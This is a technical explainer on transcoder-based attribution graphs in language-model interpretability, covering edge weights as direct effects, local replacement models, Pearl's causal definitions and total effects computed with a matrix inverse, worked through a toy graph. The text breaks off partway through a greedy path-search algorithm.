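# Direct effects, total effects and influence in transcoder attribution graphs

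## What an attribution graph contains

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model reached one output on one prompt. Its nodes represent pieces of the prompt, interpretable quantities inside the model and candidate outputs. Each edge carries a number, the direct effect of one node on another. The graphs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

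*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, "Dallas" feeds into units that represent Texas, and these combine with units for state capitals to raise the score of "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas units in the model and switched on units for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

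### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words, fragments of words and special characters) and returns a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. The transformer turns each input token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then passes these lists through a stack of layers.

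Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a layer as two additions: attention adds its output to the list at each token position, then the MLP adds its own. At any depth, the list therefore equals the embedding plus everything that earlier parts have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream and say that components read from it and write to it.

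Attention moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head computes weights over that position and the ones before it (the attention pattern), then copies in transformed versions of the residual stream from those positions, in proportion to the weights. The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the residual stream, and the MLP writes a combination of the results back. Most models also divide the residual stream by a measure of its size before each part reads it (normalisation).

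### From neurons to transcoder features

Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to many unrelated things, so they make poor nodes for a graph of the computation. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over several neurons.

Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's internal state at one place as a combination of a few active units from a very large stock. These units often correspond to recognisable concepts, but they describe only what the model represents at that place, and a graph needs to describe how one representation produces the next. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that a unit before an MLP affects a unit after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the link changes from input to input.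 An experiment on one prompt may show that a unit for Polish surnames activates some later unit, without showing whether English surnames would do the same or whether Polish surnames always do.

A transcoder avoids the problem by imitating the MLP itself. It takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, using a much wider layer in which few units are active at once. Each unit is a feature. For an MLP input h, a per-layer transcoder computes

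z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

m̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where z lists the feature activations, m̂ is the predicted MLP output, and the matrices W and vectors b come from training. The sum inside the brackets is the feature's preactivation. The function f sets small values to zero: ReLU removes negative values, and JumpReLU removes everything below a learned threshold and passes the rest unchanged. A feature with a non-zero activation on the prompt under study is an active feature. Each feature also has two vectors of its own, a row of W_enc that determines what activates it and a column of W_dec that determines what it writes.

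Training penalises both the gap between m̂ and the true MLP output and the amount of activity in z. The layer has to be wide for this to work. For the open Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used transcoders with 163,840 features at each layer. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. In a small blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 randomly chosen transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features.

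A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature write to more than one place. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper whose algorithm later tools implement, use features that read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and of all later ones. With z(ℓ) for the activations at layer ℓ, the predicted output of the MLP there is

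m̂(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) z(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) z(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) z(ℓ)

The encoder is the same as before, but each feature needs a separate decoder for every layer it writes to. In a model with L layers, this multiplies the total number of decoder parameters by roughly L/2.

Cross-layer transcoders produce graphs with shorter paths than per-layer transcoders do. Models often amplify the same information across successive layers, and per-layer transcoders represent this as a chain of near-duplicate features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a per-layer path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. The average path from input to output on a capital-city analogy had 3.7 steps with per-layer features and 2.3 with cross-layer ones. This collapse can also hide part of the model's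 computation. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other in later layers. If the model does this too, the cross-layer graph misses it.

### Building the local replacement model

The graph describes a modified copy of the model, which Ameisen and colleagues build separately for each prompt.

1. They replace every MLP with its transcoder reconstruction. The result is a working language model, but an imperfect one. With 10 million cross-layer features standing in for the MLPs of an 18-layer research model, its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test set was a demanding one, since it held only tokens that the original predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence.

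2. They add the errors back. On the chosen prompt they subtract the transcoder's reconstruction from the true MLP output at each layer and position, and insert the difference as a constant. These corrections are far from negligible: the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even with 30 million features.

3. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at the values these took when the original model ran on the prompt. A head with a fixed pattern only copies and transforms, and both operations are linear.

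The result is the local replacement model. Its activations and output scores match the original's exactly on that prompt. It is called "local" because the stored errors and attention patterns would be wrong on any other prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. Exact agreement on the prompt doesn't prove that the two models compute the answer in the same way, and only experiments on the original model can check that.

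After these steps, each feature's preactivation and each output score is a linear function of the earlier activations, with one term for each earlier node plus any bias. The thresholds inside the features remain nonlinear. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain that one-hop effects between active features are linear, but indirect effects need not be, because they pass through the thresholds of the features in between. If an intervention pushes a feature's preactivation below its threshold, the activation drops to zero, and pushing further changes nothing downstream.

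Because attribution graphs freeze attention, they don't show why the model attended to particular words, and on some prompts that is the key part of the explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph contains edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show why attention went to that word. In simpler models, the known reason is that "Aunt" came just before it. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph connects the answer "B" to features at option B but omits how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this sort.

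### Four kinds of node, and edges in one direction

An attribution graph has four types of node:

- Embedding nodes hold the tokens of the prompt, one node for each position. They have no incoming edges.
- Feature nodes hold the active features. A feature that is active at three positions gives three nodes, and by default an inactive feature gives none.
- Error nodes hold what the transcoder failed to reconstruct at a given layer and position. They have outgoing edges and no incoming ones, and nobody can label them.
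- Output nodes hold the scores of likely next tokens, and have only incoming edges. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* includes the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability.

Error nodes can dominate a graph. When Ameisen and colleagues traced why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, and they could not trace the refusal past those nodes to the prompt. Such failures and the attention cases partly explain why Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

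Edges follow the order of the computation. A feature can affect only features at later layers, and only at its own position or later ones, because attention never moves information to earlier positions. Embeddings come first and output scores last. The graph is therefore a directed acyclic graph, and no path can be much longer than the number of layers in the model.

A toy graph with four nodes has all of this except the errors. Let e be an input token, a and b two features with b at the later layer, and y an output score. Thresholds are zero, and there are no biases or error nodes. The edges are:

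| Edge | Weight |
|---|---|
| e → a | +4 |
| e → b | +10 |
| a → b | −6 |
| a → y | +3 |
| b → y | +8 |

Each edge's weight is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection, and a node's incoming edges sum to its preactivation. Feature a receives 4. Feature b receives 10 from the token and −6 from a, which sum to 4. Both sums are positive, so each feature's activation is 4. The output's incoming edges are 3 and 8, so its score is 11.

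### Where the method came from and what researchers use now

Two groups worked out the main idea in 2024. Dunefsky and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Starting from a feature of interest, they found the earlier features that contributed most to it, then repeated the search from those. Ge and colleagues combined transcoders with sparse autoencoders in GPT-2 Small and described the result as a linear computation graph with fixed attention scores. Their graph already had nodes for reconstruction errors, which they removed before analysis. Ameisen and colleagues kept the error nodes, used cross-layer features and pruned the graph as a whole, whereas Dunefsky and colleagues had pruned at each step of the search.

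Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open implementation that lets others build graphs without Anthropic's internal tools. It handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, where earlier open-source work had stopped at 2 billion. People can also use it through a web page on the interpretability platform Neuronpedia. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues counted over 7,000 graphs generated on that site in a joint review by researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. They also found that on GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally beat per-layer ones with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically.

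Per-layer transcoders remain common because they need fewer computing resources. Hanna and Ameisen used them on Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts images. Cross-layer features now have an open training library, *CLT-Forge* (2026), but it still freezes attention, and its developers still list the computational demands of training as a limitation. Labelling was long done by hand but is becoming partly automatic. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a pipeline in which language models group and name the nodes, whether these are neurons or either kind of transcoder feature.

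Whether transcoders are needed is again an open question. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs directly from MLP neurons and compares the two approaches by replacement score, which measures how much of the route from prompt to output avoids error nodes. At a realistic 10 to 100 active units, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the model's own MLPs with most neurons switched off, but TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active, did not. Ameisen and colleagues had already allowed that neurons could serve as nodes, with some loss of clarity. The edges are calculated in much the same way for neurons and transcoder features.

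### One edge, one step

Real graphs are far larger than the toy example. A cross-layer transcoder has on the order of a hundred active features at each token position, so a prompt of twenty tokens has some 2,000 feature nodes, or about two million pairs. The ordering of layers and positions permits an edge in roughly half of those pairs. Ameisen and colleagues report graphs with millions of edges even for short prompts. Pruning discards the nodes and edges that matter least to the output, but it often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

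Each of those edges describes a single step, but a reader usually wants to know how much a node matters to the answer, which can be very different. Ameisen and colleagues had the 18-layer model complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". They found that features for the word "Analytics" act on the answer mostly through intermediate features that promote an "A", then "DA", then "DAG", so the direct edges from the "Analytics" features to the output miss most of their effect. In the toy graph, the direct edge from a to y is a modest +3, but a also takes 6 away from b, which is y's main support.

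## Direct effects: what a single edge measures

The +3 on the toy graph's edge from a to y is the product of two numbers. Feature a has an activation of 4 on this prompt, and each unit of that activation adds 0.75 to y's score. For any source node s and target node t, the rule is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the source's activation. The virtual weight w(s→t) is the change in t's preactivation per unit of s's activation, with no other feature in between and with attention patterns fixed. It is "virtual" because the model stores no such number; researchers have to compute it from several of the model's and transcoder's matrices. The product A(s→t) is the edge weight, or direct effect. The toy graph's edges split as follows:

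| Edge | Source activation | Virtual weight | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| e → a | 1 | +4 | +4 |
| e → b | 1 | +10 | +10 |
| a → b | 4 | −1.5 | −6 |
| a → y | 4 | +0.75 | +3 |
| b → y | 4 | +2 | +8 |

An input token has no activation, so the table uses 1 in its place. The edge weights are the same as before, so the sums into a, b and y are still 4, 4 and 11.

### Computing the weight

Ameisen and colleagues obtain the virtual weight between two features from three factors:

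w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ W_dec(s→ℓ)ᵀ · J(s,ℓ→t) · W_enc(t)

The sum runs over the layers ℓ from s's own layer up to the one just before t's.

- W_dec(s→ℓ) is the decoder vector, which s writes into the MLP output of layer ℓ for each unit of activation.
- J is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives. It records how much each component of the residual stream at the place where t reads changes when a component changes at the place where s writes.
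- W_enc(t) is t's encoder vector, the direction in the residual stream that t responds to.

A per-layer feature writes to one layer, so its sum has one term. A cross-layer feature's sum has one term for each layer it writes to before t's layer, because t reads its input before any writes to t's own layer or later ones.

J differs from the model's ordinary Jacobian because Ameisen and colleagues compute it with stop-gradients, which make the differentiation software treat a quantity as a constant. They apply these to the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and the MLP outputs. Fixing the attention patterns and denominators makes the connection between s and t linear. Fixing the MLP outputs blocks every connection that runs through another MLP, and therefore through another feature, so the effect is direct.

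The same formula covers the other kinds of node with small changes. For a token or error node, the embedding or error vector replaces the activation times the decoder vector. For an output node, the token's unembedding vector, which converts the final residual stream into that token's logit, replaces the encoder vector. Hanna and Ameisen first subtract the average unembedding vector, so the edges into an output node account for how far the token's logit lies above the vocabulary average. This difference is what matters for the token's probability, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

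Computing the formula separately for each of two million pairs would be slow, but the product of J and W_enc(t) does not depend on the source's features, so a single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, produces it at every earlier layer and position. Hanna and Ameisen start the pass by injecting t's encoder vector as a gradient at the point where t reads. They then multiply the gradient arriving at each earlier node's location by what that node wrote. One pass gives all the edges into t, so the graph needs one pass per target, or about 2,000 for the twenty-token prompt described earlier.

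Hanna and colleagues describe older work that switched off each active feature in turn and re-ran the model every time, which was slow. Other methods used gradients as a shortcut, but their estimates were less accurate. Gradients are usually approximate because they describe only small changes, but in a transcoder attribution graph they are exact because the connection between two nodes is linear. Hanna and Ameisen report that attribution takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one, partly because they trace back from at most 7,500 features, chosen by a running estimate of their importance to the output.

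### Why the incoming edges add up, and what biases do

Because a feature's preactivation is linear in the earlier nodes, it splits into one term per node. Writing h_t for the preactivation, and leaving biases aside,

h_t = Σ_s A(s→t)

Ameisen and colleagues print a version with w(s→t) inside the sum. This must be a slip, since it ignores how active each source is. The virtual weights into b add up to 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, but b's preactivation is 4. In their introduction, they correctly state that a feature's activity is the sum of its input edges, up to its threshold.

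Ameisen and colleagues also write their transcoder without bias terms, so their sum has nothing left over. The per-layer transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen use have two kinds of bias. The encoder bias is a constant that each feature adds to its own preactivation. The decoder bias is a constant vector that each layer's transcoder adds to its output, whichever features are active. Neither belongs to a feature. The error node doesn't absorb the decoder bias either, because the error is the gap between the true MLP output and a reconstruction that already includes it. On these definitions, the full equation is

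h_t = Σ_s A(s→t) + k_t

where k_t collects t's encoder bias, whatever the decoder biases of earlier layers contribute to t, and any biases in the model itself. On one prompt, with attention and normalisation frozen, k_t is constant. It does not change when a feature's activation changes, so it has no bearing on any edge into t, but a reader who adds up a feature's edges should expect a gap of this size.

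Biases do affect downstream edges. If b had an encoder bias of −1, its incoming edges would still be +10 and −6, but its preactivation and activation would be 3. Its edge to y would therefore shrink from 8 to 6.

A target's activation decomposes into a sum of signed amounts, and large amounts can cancel. When the signs are mixed, an incoming edge therefore can't be read as a share of the activation. For example, the token e contributes 10 to a feature whose activation is 4, or 250% of it.

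### Routes inside an edge, paths between features

An edge can summarise a very large number of connections inside the original model. Ameisen and colleagues show this by expanding J into a sum over routes. A route goes from the place where s writes to the place where t reads, one layer at a time. At each layer it has two options:

- It stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged.
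- It passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's attention weight between the two positions and by its OV matrix, the fixed matrix that determines what the head copies.

Multiplying the steps gives the linear map for one route, and adding the maps for all the routes gives J. In a model with 12 heads per layer, two features at the same token position and five layers apart have 13⁵ = 371,293 routes between them. The edge weight is the sum of the contributions from all these routes, though most presumably contribute almost nothing.

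An edge between two different token positions always involves at least one attention head, because nothing else moves information between positions. When the 18-layer research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the graph has direct edges from Michael Jordan features to the "basketball" score. These edges are direct because they pass through no other feature, although attention heads carry the information between positions.

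An edge can also combine routes whose effects have opposite signs. If a's effect on b were +2 through the residual stream and −8 through one attention head, the graph would show only −6, and someone studying that head would find a stronger effect than the edge suggests.

The word "path" can mean either a route within one edge, as described above, or a chain of edges in the graph, and confusing the two leads to mistakes when adding up effects. A route touches no other feature, while every feature along a graph path such as e→a→b→y can apply its threshold. Ameisen and colleagues separate residual-direct, attention-direct and indirect influence, where the indirect kind runs through other features. An edge includes both direct kinds. Combining indirect influence over all graph paths takes a separate calculation, described in the next section.

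### Contribution on this prompt, effect per unit

An edge weight is the virtual weight multiplied by the source feature's activation, so it changes with the activation even when the virtual weight stays the same. If a's activation were 2 on another prompt with the same attention patterns, its edges to b and y would be −3 and +1.5, but the virtual weights would still be −1.5 and +0.75. If a were inactive, its edges would disappear from the graph and the virtual weights would remain.

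Dunefsky and colleagues designed their method around this split. For two features at the same position, they multiply the earlier feature's activation by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product depends only on the trained transcoders, so it is the same on every prompt, while the activation measures how much the connection matters on a given prompt. This is how they address the problem of the Polish surnames. The separation is less clean when attention heads carry part of the effect, because attention weights also change with the prompt. The w(s→t) in an attribution graph therefore has a residual part that is the same on all prompts and an attention part that varies.

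The constant part lets researchers look beyond a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for "say a number ending in 5" receive input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. An attribution graph for 36 + 59 can show only the connection from 6 + 9, because the model isn't adding a 7 and an 8.

Outside narrow domains like arithmetic, virtual weights are hard to interpret. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so nearly every pair has some non-zero weight, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. Many of the features with the largest virtual weights to a "say a game name" feature had no clear relation to games. In a larger sample, measured on about 150 million tokens, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together. Edges largely avoid this problem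 because both ends of an edge are active on the prompt.

To find the weights that matter across many prompts, Ameisen and colleagues scale each one by how often and how strongly its two features are active together. For a source i and target j with constant weight V_ij, the scaled weight is

V_ij · E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

where E is an average over a large body of text. This removed many of the unrelated features from the game example. It also made some extremely small weights look important, and it handles inhibition badly. In the toy graph, an activation of 7 in a would push b's preactivation to 10 − 10.5, below zero. The stronger a's effect on b, the less often the two features are active together, and the smaller the scaled weight becomes.

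### What stays fixed when an effect is direct

The term "direct effect" comes from research on causality. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes it as the sensitivity of Y to changes in X when all other factors in the analysis stay fixed. Keeping them fixed cuts every causal path from X to Y except the direct link. The variables between X and Y on the other paths are called mediators.

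Pearl distinguishes two ways of fixing the mediators. For the controlled direct effect, the researcher sets them to chosen values z and compares the outcomes for two values of X:

CDE = Y(x, z) − Y(x*, z)

The natural direct effect holds each mediator at the value it would have had under the starting condition x*. It can differ from the controlled direct effect. Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because without treatment the patient would take no aspirin. Its controlled direct effect is positive when aspirin is set to a non-zero level.

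In a linear system this difference disappears. Pearl notes that the direct effect then equals the path coefficient, the number on the arrow, whatever values the mediators have. An edge weight is a direct effect of this kind. If X is the source's activation, changing from 0 to a_s, and Y is the target's preactivation or output score, the direct effect is a_s · w(s→t). In the toy graph, y = 0.75a + 2b. Switching a off lowers y from 11 to 8 if b stays at 4, and from 23 to 20 if b stays at 10, the value b would have without a. Both changes are 3, the weight of the edge from a to y.

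The agreement with Pearl's definition has two limits. First, the edge measures an effect on the target's preactivation, before the threshold. If e's contribution to b disappeared while a stayed at 4, b's preactivation would fall by 10, from 4 to −6, but its activation would fall only by 4, because activations can't go below zero.

Attention patterns are mediators too. In the real model, a feature can change where later heads attend and thereby change the output. An attribution graph leaves this out of both direct and indirect effects. On the acronym prompt from the previous section, "National" has little influence on the answer "DAG" in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly through attention patterns.

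An edge is a linear effect with nearly everything else held fixed, so experiments on single edges rarely give surprising results. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if researchers change a feature in the original model and keep attention patterns frozen, the direct effect on the next feature is nearly guaranteed to match the graph. Experiments can instead test whether the effect continues as predicted through later features.

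### "Direct" depends on the choice of nodes

Whether an effect is direct depends on which variables the model includes. Pearl gives the example of a firm that relies on agents to carry out a decision. A model that leaves out the agents has a direct link from the decision to its outcome, while a more detailed model could place the agents between the two.

The toy graph behaves the same way. Suppose the transcoder had no feature a, and its other features read and wrote whatever was needed to produce the same values. On this prompt, a depends only on e, so its two outgoing effects would pass to e. The edge from e to b would be 10 − 6 = +4, a new edge from e to y would have weight +3, and the edge from b to y would stay at +8. Feature b and the output would still be 4 and 11, but the graph would describe a different computation, in which e affects y directly and the −6 edge into b is gone.

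Cross-layer transcoders do something similar to real graphs. For example, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they collapse the seven-step Copenhagen chain into features at layer 1. A single edge carries the effect of such a feature on a much later node, adding up everything the feature wrote at the layers before that node.

Ameisen and colleagues think such chains often contain little computation, because in many models the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. Normalisation then divides by a larger number, so older information shrinks relative to newer information unless some layer writes it again. If the seven Copenhagen steps only rewrite the same information, one feature is a fair summary of them and makes the graph easier to read. The graph is also more robust, because when a per-layer transcoder misses the feature at one step, the chain breaks and the researcher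 can't trace the effect further back.

The other reading is that the shortcut attributes to the model a causal structure it doesn't have. Ameisen and colleagues' training objective penalises each feature according to its activation times the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes equally strongly to seven layers, that length is √7, or about 2.6, times what it would be for one layer. Seven separate features, each writing to one layer with the same activation and strength, would together incur seven times the penalty of one. The objective therefore favours a single early feature wherever one can reproduce the later MLP outputs, even if the model computes those outputs in stages.

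This can happen with computation that actually has several steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests cross-layer transcoders on a small Boolean model whose true mechanism is known. The transcoders can replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of single-step circuits and still match the model's behaviour. Per-layer transcoders can make this kind of error too. A note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread considers a one-layer model that computes absolute value with two ReLU neurons. It concludes that transcoders can diverge from the mechanism of the model they imitate even though they must match its intermediate results.

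The problem also affects experiments. Ameisen and colleagues warn against testing a cross-layer feature by adding its decoder vector at every layer while the model runs. In the original model, what the feature writes at layer 2 may cause what it writes at layer 3. Adding both would count the same effect twice, and the error could become large over many layers.

For the Copenhagen prompt, the reinforcement between Copenhagen and Denmark features in the per-layer graph gives some support to the second reading, because it is more than the repetition of one concept. But that graph also describes a replacement model. Suppressing the Copenhagen signal at a middle layer of the original model could help decide between the readings. If the later Copenhagen and Denmark activity falls, the later layers depend on the earlier ones, and the single edge from layer 1 leaves out steps that the model uses.

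## Total effects: summing signed paths with a matrix inverse

In the toy graph, the total effect of a on y is the direct edge of +3 plus a's effect on y through b. Computing it requires a rule for the effect along one path and a way to add up all the paths.

### The effect along one path

Each unit of a's activation lowers b by 1.5, and each unit of b's activation adds 2 to y. Through b, one unit of a therefore changes y by −1.5 × 2 = −3. Feature a has an activation of 4, so the path a→b→y contributes −12. For a path from s to t through intermediate features m₁ to m_k, the rule is

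path effect = a_s · w(s→m₁) · w(m₁→m₂) · … · w(m_k→t)

A path's effect is the source's activation multiplied by the virtual weights of its edges. The activations of the intermediate features aren't included, because a change in the source passes through an intermediate feature at the same rate however active that feature is.

This holds only while no feature crosses its threshold (see the next section). When a feature stays above its threshold, its activation changes by the same amount as its preactivation.

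Feature a has two paths to y. The direct path contributes +3 and the path through b contributes −12, so the total effect is −9. Ablation confirms this. When a is set to zero, b's preactivation rises from 4 to 10, and y rises by 9, from 11 to 2 × 10 = 20. A reader who looked only at the direct edge would expect y to fall to 8.

### Paths that share edges

When the system is locally linear, contributions along different paths can be added even if the paths share an edge. In the toy graph, the token e reaches y along e→b→y and e→a→b→y, which both end with the edge from b to y. The two paths contribute 20 and −12, and their sum, 8, is the weight of that shared edge. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a paper on reading and editing transformers directly, discusses the worry about double counting shared edges in connection with earlier work by Abnar and Zuidema, who combined attention weights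 across layers. They treated the attention graph as a network of pipes, with the weights as capacities, and computed the maximum flow. Capacities can't be negative, so their method doesn't suit signed contributions. The paper argues that signed contributions don't need it, because local linearity lets them be added across paths.

Because paths can overlap, adding the total effects of several sources can give the wrong effect for ablating them together. Ablating both a and b lowers y by 11, to zero, but their total effects on y, −9 and +8, sum to −1, which would predict a rise of 1. The sum is wrong because a's total includes −12 that runs through b, and this contribution disappears once b is held at zero. For a group of features, the correct sum includes only paths that leave the group and never return.

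Tokens and error nodes don't have this problem because they have no incoming edges, so no path from one of them passes through another. Their total effects on an output, plus the bias contributions, add up to the full score. The toy graph has only one such node, e, and its total effect on y is 11.

### From the chain rule to a matrix inverse

The chain rule of calculus extends the calculation to any graph. Let M(t,s) be the change in t's activation per unit change in s's, when a researcher changes s and lets everything after it respond. Any change that reaches t must arrive over one of t's incoming edges, so for two different nodes

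M(t,s) = Σ_m w(m→t) · M(m,s)

where M(s,s) = 1. For a and y, this gives 0.75 × 1 + 2 × (−1.5) = −2.25, and multiplying by a's activation of 4 gives −9 again.

Now arrange the virtual weights in a matrix W, with one row for each target and one column for each source, so that W[t,s] = w(s→t). The equations for all pairs become one:

M = W M + I

The identity matrix I supplies the 1 for each node's effect on itself. Moving the terms around gives (I − W) M = I, so M = (I − W)⁻¹. *Position* (2026), a paper about systems made of several AI agents, derives the same formula for the effect of one agent on another. Subtracting each node's effect on itself leaves the matrix of total effects per unit of source activation:

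T = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

Multiplying each column by its source's activation gives the total effects themselves. Leaving out the one-step part, T − W, gives the indirect effects.

The inverse adds up paths because of how matrix multiplication works. The entry of W² for target t and source s is

(W²)[t,s] = Σ_m W[t,m] · W[m,s]

Each term is the product of the virtual weights along one two-step path from s through m to t. If either edge is missing, the term is zero. W² therefore sums all the two-step paths, W³ sums all the three-step paths, and so on, and

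T = W + W² + W³ + …

For the toy graph, the row of each matrix that belongs to y reads as follows:

| Source | One step (W) | Two steps (W²) | Three steps (W³) | Sum per unit | Activation | Total effect on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 0 | +23 | −12 | +11 | 1 | +11 |
| a | +0.75 | −3 | 0 | −2.25 | 4 | −9 |
| b | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 4 | +8 |

The token e has no direct edge to y, yet it accounts for y's entire score. Stopping the sum early can give the wrong total. After two steps, e's total is 23, more than twice the correct value, because the only negative path has three steps.

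Total effects are also more stable than direct effects when the set of nodes changes. Removing node a from the toy graph in the previous section changed e's direct effects, but e's total effect on y is still 11, with 3 along its new edge to y and 8 through b. The inverse has the general property that absorbing a feature into its neighbours leaves the total effects between the remaining nodes unchanged, provided that the absorbed feature would have stayed active.

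The order of rows and columns is a common source of mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues use the same inverse in their pruning code, on unsigned, normalised edges, and their matrix also has targets in rows and sources in columns. Their published pseudocode multiplies the result on the right by the vector of output weights. With this layout, the product gives the effects of the output nodes on everything else, which are all zero because output nodes have no outgoing edges. The vector has to go on the left to give each node's weighted effect on the outputs.

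### Why the series ends

An infinite series raises the question of whether it converges. For an attribution graph the question doesn't arise, because the series has finitely many terms. The proof takes three steps:

1. An entry of Wᵏ can be non-zero only if the graph contains a path of exactly k edges between the two nodes.
2. The graph has no cycles, so a path visits each node at most once. In a graph with n nodes, no path has more than n − 1 edges, and Wⁿ is therefore zero.
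3. Suppose K is the length of the longest path. Multiplying out (I − W)(I + W + … + Wᴷ) leaves I − Wᴷ⁺¹, which is I. The finite sum is therefore the exact inverse.

The same argument works with matrices alone. If the nodes are listed in the order of the computation, W has non-zero entries only below its diagonal. Any such matrix is nilpotent, meaning that some power of it is zero.

The series is short because every edge goes to a later layer, so a path can visit at most one feature per layer. The cross-layer transcoder for Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model has 17 layers of features, because the model's first layer has no MLP. The longest possible path goes from a token through 17 features to an output, so it has 18 edges. *One Nonlinearity Left*, a blog post that rebuilds the method at small scale, found numerically that the eighth power of the matrix was exactly zero in a toy transcoder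 with eight layers and 306 active nodes. The post used unsigned, normalised edges, but these are non-zero in the same places as the signed ones, so the eighth power of the signed matrix is also zero.

The formula holds whatever the size of the weights. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for changing facts a language model has learned, adds the condition that the norm of the matrix, a measure of its size, must be below 1. The proof uses this condition to show that the powers of the matrix shrink towards zero and that I − W has an inverse. The condition is sufficient but not necessary here. The toy graph's W contains an entry of 10, so all the usual norms are at least 10, but the series still ends after three terms. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues note that their matrix is nilpotent and compute the sum by repeated multiplication. Each round adds paths one step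 longer, so the result is exact once the number of rounds reaches the length of the longest path.

### Adding up paths without listing them

There are far too many paths to add up one at a time. A single token position with 100 active features spread evenly over 17 layers has about six per layer. A path from the token to an output can pass through any one of the six features at each layer or skip the layer. That gives seven options per layer and 7¹⁷ paths in all, or about 230 trillion. Paths that move between positions add many more.

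The total effects on one output nevertheless take only about one multiplication and one addition per edge. The calculation starts at the output and works backwards, so that each node can use the finished totals of the nodes after it. In the toy graph, the effects on y per unit of activation are:

- b: 2
- a: 0.75 + (−1.5) × 2 = −2.25
- e: 4 × (−2.25) + 10 × 2 = 11

The line for e covers three paths but uses only two products, because a's total already combines the two paths that continue from a. This is a triangular solve, the standard way to solve equations whose matrix has entries on only one side of the diagonal. For the earlier twenty-token prompt, with about 2,000 features and a million edges, it takes about a million multiplications.

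The starting point can also be a combination of outputs. With a weight of +1 on one token and −1 on another, a single solve gives every node's total effect on the difference between the two scores. Researchers often want this quantity, for example when asking why a model answered "Austin" and not "Sacramento".

The full inverse gives the total effects between all pairs of nodes but takes more computation. Inverting a triangular matrix with n rows takes roughly n³/6 multiplications, or 1.3 billion for 2,000 nodes and 70 billion for 7,500. Modern hardware handles either easily. Ameisen and colleagues report that most of the computation in building a graph goes to the backward passes that produce the edges. Memory is a tighter limit, and Hanna and Ameisen trace back from no more than 7,500 features partly because larger graphs fit poorly in it.

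### Following the strongest paths

The backward search of Dunefsky and colleagues avoids the full sum. It is greedy, which means that it keeps the best candidates at each step and never goes back to the ones it dropped. From a target feature, it proceeds as follows:

1. Compute how much each earlier transcoder feature, attention head and token embedding contributes to the target, and keep the N largest contributions.
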